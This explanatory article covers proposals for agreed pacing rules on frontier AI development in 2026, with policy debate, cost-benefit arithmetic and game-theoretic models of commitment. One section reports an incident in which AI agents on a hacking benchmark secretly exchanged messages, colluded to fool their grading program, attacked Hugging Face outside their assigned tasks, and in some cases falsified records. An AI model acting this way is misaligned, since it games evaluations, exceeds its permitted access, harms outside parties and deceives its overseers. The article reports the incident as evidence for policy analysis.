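# Jointly agreed pacing rules for frontier AI development

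## What a pacing rule is and how the idea reached the leading companies

A pacing rule is a limit that two or more parties accept on how fast each may make its artificial intelligence (AI) more capable. The parties can be governments or frontier developers, meaning the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI models of their time. Within a single day in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX and a co-founder of Google DeepMind all publicly supported slower development, but none proposed a complete rule.

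Four kinds of rule recur in the proposals. A compute cap limits how much computing power a developer may use. A common limit is a measured level of capability that no party may pass until that party meets a stated safety condition. A conditional pause is a promise to stop a specified activity if a test gives a specified result, and to resume only under a stated condition. A waiting period is a required delay between finishing a model and using it to develop later models. Which of these rules would slow development depends on how developers make models.

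### How developers build a frontier model

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and after each guess the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer a little more likely. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text at the end of this stage, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8 and a loss of about 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, perplexity falls to 4 and loss to about 1.39.

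The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Pretraining loss does not measure any of this, so two models with the same loss can differ a good deal in what they can do.

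Capability grows from two inputs, training compute and algorithmic progress. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, using methods four times as efficient as those of the base year, has an effective compute of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. This model would fall under a cap of 10^26 FLOP on raw compute, although reaching the same capability with the older methods would have taken twice the permitted amount.

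In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many had taken far less, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A training cap of 10^26 FLOP would not have restricted these models, some of which advanced the frontier.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research faster. Suppose a developer takes twelve months to produce a new generation of models, and each generation halves the time to the next, to six months, then three months, then six weeks. A four-month safety review fits within the twelve-month and six-month intervals but not the three-month one. The halving is invented, and the true rate is uncertain. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We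 Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI had become better at building its successors.

### The seven parts of a rule

A complete pacing rule has seven parts, and saying that companies should "slow down" leaves most of them unspecified. The table shows each part for a hypothetical agreement between two companies, A and B.

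| Part | What it settles | The rule between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Who must comply | A and B |
| Quantity measured | What both sides count | How many of 100 secret AI-research tasks a model completes without human help |
| Limit | The value that no party may pass | 60 tasks |
| Trigger | The event that brings the limit into force | A model at either company completes 40 tasks |
| Condition for going on | What a party must show before it may pass the limit | Its monitoring catches at least 95 of 100 acts of sabotage that outside testers have planted |
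| Means of checking | How each side learns what the other is doing | An outside team inside each company runs both tests on every model, including models still in training |
| Consequence of breach | What a violation costs | The other company is free of the limit, and the violator loses a deposit of $2 billion |

In March, A's best model completes 43 tasks and B's completes 31. A's score brings the limit into force for both companies. In June, A's next model reaches 58 while still in training, and A halts the run because a few more weeks would take it past 60. In September, A's monitoring catches 91 of the 100 planted acts, which is too few, so A keeps waiting. In December it catches 96, and A resumes training. B has kept training throughout, well under the limit, and its best model now completes 52 tasks. A's lead has shrunk from 12 tasks in March to 6 in December. Both companies followed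 the rule fully, but only A was delayed, by six months, and a company in A's position would surely foresee this before signing.

The agreement needs each part. Without a condition for going on, 60 tasks would be a permanent limit, and without a means of checking, A could not tell whether B was hiding a model that completes 70. Companies commonly have unreleased models. 凤凰网 reported that the charts Anthropic published in December 2026 include three internal models, from August, September and November, that it had not released. The trigger is the easiest part for drafters to simplify, since it can be a fixed date written into the agreement.

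### Measures that resemble a pacing rule

A company can slow itself without any agreement. In November 2026 Anthropic promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise and finds the delay absurdly short. A promise of 14 months would be just as one-sided, because OpenAI and Google would owe nothing in return and Anthropic could withdraw it without breaking a deal.

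A permanent ban sets a limit but no condition for going on. The nearest American proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's, which *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes as an attempt to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Amodei is explicit that by pacing he does not mean halting training or technical progress, and his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. A conditional pause still counts as a pacing rule, even though Amodei avoids the word "pause", because it halts a named activity and specifies what would restart it.

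A release licence governs who may use a finished model. In the summer of 2026 the US government came close to operating such a system. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" while officials assessed its capabilities, then gave the public access on 9 July. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of their hacking ability. Neither step limited what the companies could train next or how they could use their own models internally. If the danger lies in AI speeding up AI research, much of that danger arises before release.

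An export control is a state's restriction on what its firms may sell abroad, such as advanced chips. It can slow a rival, but the rival has not agreed to it and gets nothing for complying. Export controls and pacing rules can coexist, though uneasily. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

### From the 2023 letter to the employees' statement

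The first widely noticed request for a coordinated slowdown came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A few days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) explained that the letter did not ask labs to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. The FAQs described the models to be paused as "larger" than GPT-4, while the letter had said "more powerful". The difference matters for a rule because algorithmic progress can make a smaller model more powerful than a larger one.

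More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), but the pause did not happen. Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months after its release that he had never expected it to stop the companies, and that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". By then the institute was publicizing calls for regulation from the letter's signatories in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023).

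Amodei thought at the time that a pause made little sense, and his later explanation is one of the better objections to the 2023 letter. He argued that the extra months would have been of little use because the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anybody effectively. Studying them for signs of dangerous behavior would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. As late as January 2026 he had a different objection, that slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, treats the September essay as a change from that position.

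*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from inside the industry, appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The published version lists 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the number at about 1,337 in a newsletter. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan, Google's head of AI safety, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

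The employees asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted these tools built before any decision to use them, and did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like the labs to begin designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

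### The three steps of September 2026

By early September, opinion at OpenAI had moved in the same direction. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, granted that there was a real argument for training smarter models quickly, because defenders will need strong AI against other AI, but he called the idea of racing ahead at all costs "absurd" in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted on 7 September. The same week, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would support international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026).

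Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He attributed his change of mind to the onset of recursive self-improvement and to what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. In that incident, a swarm of AI agents (models that act on computers by themselves) carried out cyberattacks that nobody had requested and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would now be valuable, because researchers can learn so much from current models about what goes wrong.

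His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, continuous sight of its work. Their job is to verify that it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
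3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

The agreements proposed in step three range from fairly easy to very hard to reach. As ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarizes the essay, the most feasible agreement would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compared to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side its deterrent. This speed limit is the closest the essay comes to a pacing rule between states.

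Berkowitz reports that endorsements came within hours of the essay's publication at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, wrote "Dario is right." Berkowitz notes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which must mean recent ones, since he signed the 2023 letter. At 12:30 p.m. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said the subject had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow* (Gupta, 2026) also reports his remark about the discussions inside OpenAI. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through.

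### What the endorsements left open

Hassabis's caveat was fair, because the agreement of 12 September covers very little of the seven parts of a rule. The most definite part is the means of checking. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic. Musk's three words do not commit his company to anything. In a later accord, the White House urged the whole industry to take similar steps.

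It is uncertain who would take part in an agreement. Amodei's second step refers to frontier companies in democratic countries, which would include Meta, but within days Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown. Berkowitz found nobody in China changing their mind in a similar way.

No one gave a number for the limit or defined "slow". Altman came closest when he wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to build or use) have significant costs. This is almost meaningless as a standard, because outsiders can't observe how fast OpenAI would have gone without monitoring and safety cases, and a company could meet it by spending one extra week on testing.

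Another question is who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that the man proposing the slowdown runs the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made nearly the opposite complaint. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the episode would look like a bid for regulation that favors them. Karpf's doubt would remain even if the companies did slow down voluntarily, since they would still be choosing the pace themselves.

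The quantity to measure remained unspecified for ten weeks. On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5 and suggested basing common limits on loss and other measurements. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to basing a limit on loss.

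## The argument for agreeing to slow down, and the objections to it

The endorsements of September 2026 gave the companies a direction and hardly any numbers. The case for that direction rests on four premises:

1. AI is becoming more capable faster than developers are learning to make it safe.
2. Developers would use extra time to lower the risk.
3. Competition stops any one developer from slowing down enough alone.
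4. The reduction in risk is worth more than the benefits that arrive late.

### Is capability outrunning safety?

The best-known evidence for the first premise is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety group.

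In under a week the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together to fool the program that scored them. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents falsified small parts of the record.

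Ordinary mistakes made this possible. The tasks were broken, and a shared internal system let agents notice one another's activity. A skeptic could fairly conclude that OpenAI needs to isolate its agents better, which it can do without anyone slowing down.

The gaps in OpenAI's oversight are harder to dismiss. The newsletter writer Zvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that models had shared a message board during months of training, and that OpenAI found out only after the attack. The outside investigators had so many long transcripts to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Amodei says similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

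One incident can't show that the gap is widening, though. The legal publication Lawfare cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. Nobody has a comparable figure for safety, so the premise relies on comparing a measured rate with an unmeasured one. Measurement itself may be falling behind. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Zvi quotes, noted in the summer that METR could not evaluate models' autonomy on tasks longer than 13 hours.

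### What extra time would buy

Amodei thinks researchers can learn enough from current models, unlike those of 2023, to make extra time worthwhile. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July statement, lists more specific uses for the time, including building better tools for seeing what happens inside a model, giving outside auditors plenty of practice, auditing individual incidents in detail, and developing defenses against biological attack.

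The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, examines the premise under the name "capability restraint". He thinks safe development depends on such restraint, progress in safety research, and good evaluation of risk. At each stage, developers need enough time to ensure that the AI they build next will not destroy humanity. Carlsmith wants AI to do much of the safety research, since human researchers are too scarce and slow, but he points out that AIs will need time for it too.

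Suppose people do the safety work and each generation of models takes twelve months. Now suppose AI makes safety research ten times as fast but also shortens each generation to one month. Each generation then gets the equivalent of ten months of safety work instead of twelve, and the models are more capable.

Extra time helps only if developers use it for safety, and a promise to go slower does not oblige them to. A company that devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research over a twelve-month generation gives it the equivalent of 0.6 months of the company's full capacity. A six-month delay raises that to 0.9 months, while doubling the share to 10% without a delay raises it to 1.2. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a minimum share for safety among its options for pacing. Zvi likes the idea as a complement to mandatory safety cases, though he expects trouble in defining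 what counts. Some items on Thomas's list depend less on computing power. Auditors, for example, need time because they get practice by auditing one model after another.

Carlsmith also acknowledges that restraint can backfire. International restraint tends to concentrate power over AI, a clumsy attempt can cause a backlash without improving safety, and cautious countries may lose ground to authoritarian ones. Progress can also build up during a slowdown and then arrive all at once. He still favors "building the brakes", which means giving the world the option to stop if the evidence calls for it. But he accepts that the restraint actually on offer could do more harm than good, even while serious risk remains.

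### Why one developer cannot slow down enough

A developer can slow down alone by "burning a lead", Carlsmith's term for spending a head start on safety work and resuming before a rival passes. A company with a three-month lead gets at most three months this way before it must resume or fall behind, and the companies still racing will go on creating the danger it wanted to avoid. Anthropic's promised 14-day wait would fit within almost any lead.

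Some people think that developers give in to this reasoning too easily. After the Hugging Face attack, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that it was no longer rational for anyone at a frontier lab to do capabilities research, because each person or lab that stops makes stopping easier for the others. Zvi disagreed, but was much less confident than he had been two weeks earlier. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what is so difficult, given that four of the people apparently trapped in the race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. Carlsmith suggests that each side may well prefer to go slowly as long as the other does. These are good reasons to think an agreement is possible, but much weaker reasons to think that if one company stopped for a year, the others would join it.

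Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is another obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of it may deter labs from cooperating on safety even when cooperation is plainly beneficial. According to Lawfare, a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, and also the kind of cooperation most likely to cause antitrust trouble. Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow development at the expense of their paying subscribers.

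### The price of delay

Many of the arguments for speed come from Amodei himself. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the medicine, every year of delay means deaths that AI could have prevented, and a rough calculation shows how much the delay would have to reduce risk to be justified.

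About 8 billion people are alive, and about 60 million die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths. A one-year delay would then result in 60 million deaths, while human extinction would kill 8 billion people. The delay saves lives in expectation if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, which is 60 million divided by 8 billion. If AI would prevent one death in ten, the threshold is 0.075 points.

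Thomas puts the chance of an outcome roughly as bad as extinction, or worse, at about 40%. At that estimate, a one-year delay would have to remove only about a fiftieth of the risk to meet the higher threshold. For someone who puts the total risk at 0.5%, no delay could meet that threshold.

The calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for delay, and economic growth, which would weaken it. If AI added two percentage points to annual growth, starting a year late would leave incomes about 2% lower for as long as the faster growth lasted. The calculation also assumes that a slowdown postpones every benefit by a full year, which is probably too pessimistic, since hospitals and laboratories could keep putting existing models to use. Johnnie Moore, whom the Future of Life Institute quotes as a supporter of a ban on superintelligence, wants rapid work on AI tools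 that help cure diseases and thinks this doesn't require smarter-than-human machines.

The fourth premise looks sound for a delay of a year or two, at least to anyone who accepts the first two premises and thinks the risk is more than tiny. It weakens as the delay gets longer. Under the generous assumption about medicine, a ten-year halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by 7.5 percentage points to be worthwhile.

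### The case against any slowdown

David Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, objects more to what Anthropic and OpenAI want in return for a slowdown than to the slowdown itself. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that the two companies are the frontier, so they can simply agree not to build superintelligence. He told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability. He argues that liability and market pressure already discipline them.

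Sacks wrote that "permissionless innovation is how America won the internet" in a post quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He wants the government to address AI's risks "in a targeted way". In June he had warned that the country would depart from a pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Much of his concern is that China will catch up.

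His advice to the companies carries an antitrust risk, because plaintiffs look for agreements between competitors not to build a product. The subscribers' lawsuit was filed about a week later. Liability also works poorly for the largest harms. Amodei estimates that a more capable swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which few companies could pay, and a court would award the money only after the harm was done. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside a company's own test, and product liability may not cover a model that nobody has bought.

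Zvi, who supports the July statement, sorts the objections to a pause into three: coordination is too hard, the benefits are too great to give up, or AI will not become powerful enough to need one. Critics of the statement also raised a political objection, and Zvi notes that some see any preparation for collective action as "international tyranny". Hammond answers that people first accepted a common authority to avoid killing each other, and that an uncontrolled surge in AI could itself concentrate power and destabilize society.

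Supporters and critics of a slowdown may want AI to advance at much the same speed. Dean Ball, who signed the statement and works at OpenAI, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". He and other signatories fear the acceleration that Hammond describes, in which an improvement that took three to six months in 2026 would take a day or less. Critics who call for "fast" AI mostly don't expect anything like that, and without it pacing rules would have little effect.

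### The case for a halt

Senator Bernie Sanders thinks the companies' own statements already justify stopping them. In an August letter, he quoted promises by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to stop or delay development under certain conditions, and told them those conditions now held. On 3 September he announced a bill to make them stop. In a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he argued that if the companies' leaders admit to losing control, society would be irresponsible to let them continue.

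Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports support from employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but describes the bill as unlikely to pass Congress.

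Sanders's bill defines superintelligence too broadly, as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". On the day he announced it, OpenAI released a model that its president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, so the bill's permanent ban could plausibly reach products already on sale.

Other supporters of a halt care mostly about timing. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to act now and not wait for another warning shot. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, argues for acting early because nobody knows where the dangerous line is, which makes going right up to it reckless. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the July statement was far too soft. In remarks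 reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. He thought the employees should have asked for the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition led by online video creators, falls between pacing and a halt. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered the campaign in October. The creators call for a global slowdown by international agreement, with governments tracking AI chips and an international watchdog checking compliance. They also join the call not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that developers can do so safely and the public accepts it. This limit comes with conditions for proceeding, so it is close in form to a pacing rule between states.

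Carlsmith argues that the most extreme halts leave out a difficult part of the problem, which is continuing safety research while capability stands still. Stopping early also means studying weaker models, so Amodei's complaint about 2023 would partly apply. But supporters of pacing have no good answer yet to the objection about where the danger begins. The 60-task limit between companies A and B protects people only if the danger begins above 60 tasks, and the drafters would be guessing whether it does.

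### Companies as authors of the rule

Karpf is willing to believe that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects that every proposal in the plan benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise any of them that gets in its way. He especially expects the embedded evaluators to fail. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, Karpf expects a relationship closer to the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He thinks an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.

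The Hugging Face investigation is a small test of this. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR could say where it disagreed with a removal. The investigators admit that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some judgment calls in the drafting. They also published findings that badly embarrassed OpenAI. Karpf seems right that such access is fragile when a company can withdraw it. Amodei partly addresses this by asking governments to require embedded evaluators at the other frontier companies.

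### Who would gain from a pacing rule

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), Sacks acknowledged the following March that Anthropic's motive might be ideological, but he still objected to requiring companies to get Washington's permission to release models. Sincerity does not settle the objection, because a company can profit from rules it sincerely supports.

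Who benefits depends on the kind of rule. Under the common limit between A and B, the leader had to stop and its lead fell from 12 tasks to 6. A leader trying to rig the market would probably not choose that rule. A different rule could let every company add at most 10 tasks a year. If each adds the full 10, then while the rule lasts, A stays 12 tasks ahead of B and a newcomer at 10 tasks cannot catch up. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which sounds more like the yearly cap than the common limit.

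The evidence of capture from 2026 is mixed. Axios reports that Anthropic proposed in June that the government have standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to global revenue. That authority would apply to Anthropic too, and officials made it restrict two of its own models that summer. But support for the July statement was strongest at Anthropic, which Karpf considers the leader. By one count in Zvi's newsletter, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. Capture would explain that pattern, but so would Anthropic hiring people who worry about AI.

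Slower development might also save money. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. The antitrust exemption deserves the most suspicion, because it would let competitors agree on how fast to improve their products. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Hammond would limit any exemption to an industry consortium that shares safety practices, pays for outside evaluation and enforces coordinated delays. That would leave less room for abuse, but it would still allow the coordinated delays that the subscribers are suing over.

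### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on how fast AI will improve once it does most of the research. If new generations of models keep arriving every few months, evaluators have some chance of keeping up, and Sacks's targeted measures might be enough. If they arrive daily, nobody could test one before the next replaced it. The change would appear first in the companies' internal records, which is a reason to give outsiders access to them even if no one ever agrees to a limit.

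People also disagree about what the Hugging Face attack showed. If better isolation and working test tasks stop such incidents, the attack was mostly an engineering failure. Further incidents at companies that had made those fixes would suggest that the models themselves tend to behave this way, and that the tendency becomes more dangerous as they become more capable.

The value of a year of safety research is even more uncertain. Nobody has measured how much it lowers the risk, although the fourth premise depends on that number. Supporters of a halt add that the dangerous level of capability may be close and that no one would recognize it in time, whereas a common limit requires people to be able to choose a level safely below it.

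The last dispute is about whether rivals would follow a company that stopped first. Irving thinks its example would make stopping easier for them, and Amodei thinks pacing needs coordination across the industry. No frontier developer has yet stopped for long enough to find out.

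## Why promises to slow down are hard to keep

A company that slows down first risks that its rivals won't follow. An agreement would remove that risk only if the rivals kept to it after the company had slowed down, and they may have good reasons not to. A deal that would benefit all parties can fail because at least one of them will later gain by breaking it, which is called a commitment problem.

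The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956, later a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*) that people need promises whenever an agreement leaves one of them an incentive to cheat. He gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. Both would be better off, but once free, the prisoner would have no reason to keep a promise not to inform on the kidnapper. The prisoner could solve this by doing something compromising in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him into silence. This act would be a commitment device, an arrangement that makes breaking a promise either impossible or worse for the person who made it than keeping it.

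Companies normally use contracts to make their promises binding. Schelling calls the right to be sued the power to make a promise, because nobody would lend money to a company that no court could force to repay it. But he also notes that courts may refuse to enforce agreements on prices. They could easily do the same with an agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly. States that sign a treaty usually have no court that can compel them to keep it.

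In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer peace to a gunfight that might kill them. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. This is a commitment problem rather than ordinary mistrust, because neither misunderstands the other. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) likewise assumes that the parties know everything relevant about each other, and shows that bargaining can still fail if they have an incentive to break a deal and cannot bind themselves to keep it. Talks between Washington and Beijing, or between OpenAI and Anthropic, could therefore clear up misunderstandings without solving a commitment problem.

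### Whether a party would rather cheat

In a prisoner's dilemma, a party does better by breaking a pacing rule whatever the others do, even if it is certain they will all keep to it. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, it prefers to go slowly if it is sure the others will, and races only if they race.

Carlsmith thinks AI may be closer to an assurance game, and gives illustrative odds for two countries trying to build superintelligence. A country puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds the system first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor is rushing, the country does better to rush too. If the competitor is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which could easily outweigh the benefits of winning.

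Which game the countries are playing depends on both these odds and how bad each thinks the other's victory would be. The table gives the expected scores for one country, where extinction is 0 and a world led by its own side is 100. The scores are based on the assumptions that going slowly leads to a world halfway in value between the two sides' victories, and that if both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first.

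| What the two countries do | If the rival's victory scores 20 | If the rival's victory scores 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 54 | 47.25 |
| This country rushes alone | 50 | 50 |
| Both rush | 29 | 26 |
| The rival rushes alone | 8 | 2 |

At a score of 20, the country prefers to go slowly if its rival does, so this is an assurance game. At 5, it prefers to cheat even when its rival goes slowly, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The preference switches at about 11. A government that considers its rival's victory almost as bad as extinction therefore has a reason to cheat, even though going slowly together would cut the risk of extinction from 55% to 10%.

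Much of the disagreement about racing is about this score. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models states for which the harm of coming second has no limit. Because a catastrophe would hurt winner and loser alike, it doesn't affect their choice, which depends instead on the fear of coming second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the prisoner's dilemma as a central assumption of the case for racing and rejects it, partly because winning may be worth less than racers think and partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The assurance game seems the more plausible description of two American companies, whose leaders presumably don't think a rival's success would be almost as bad as the end of the world,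 but it is much less certain that it describes the United States and China.

Fearon thinks a few states in an assurance game should easily solve it by talking if coordination is really their only problem. But Carlsmith points out that a party that does not believe in the danger will rush whatever others do, and would not want a deal under which everyone slows down. A party's position in the race may also matter. In an experiment with a simplified AI race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants responded to their opponent's previous choices, and that those who were behind chose unsafe development more often.

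### How long a breach can stay hidden

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a party may keep a promise if it expects to need the others' cooperation later. An agreement is self-enforcing when all parties prefer to keep the rule at every stage without an outside power to compel them. Whether they do depends on how quickly the others would discover a breach.

Let each party receive R in every period in which all of them keep the rule. A cheat receives T per period until the others discover the breach, which takes L periods. After that everyone races permanently, and the cheat receives P per period. The discount factor d is how much a party values a benefit one period from now, compared with the same benefit today. At d = 0.9, it counts for 90% as much. Keeping the rule forever is worth

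R / (1 − d)

and cheating is worth

T(1 − d^L) / (1 − d) + d^L × P / (1 − d).

The first term is the benefit from cheating before discovery, and the second is what the cheat gets from the race afterwards. Multiplying both totals by (1 − d) and rearranging shows that keeping the rule is at least as good when

d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The right-hand side is the gain from cheating divided by what the cheat loses on discovery. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, this ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. At d = 0.9, keeping the rule is worth 30 in total. Cheating is worth about 28.7 if discovery takes six periods and 30.9 if it takes seven, so L, the number of periods before discovery, can be at most 6.

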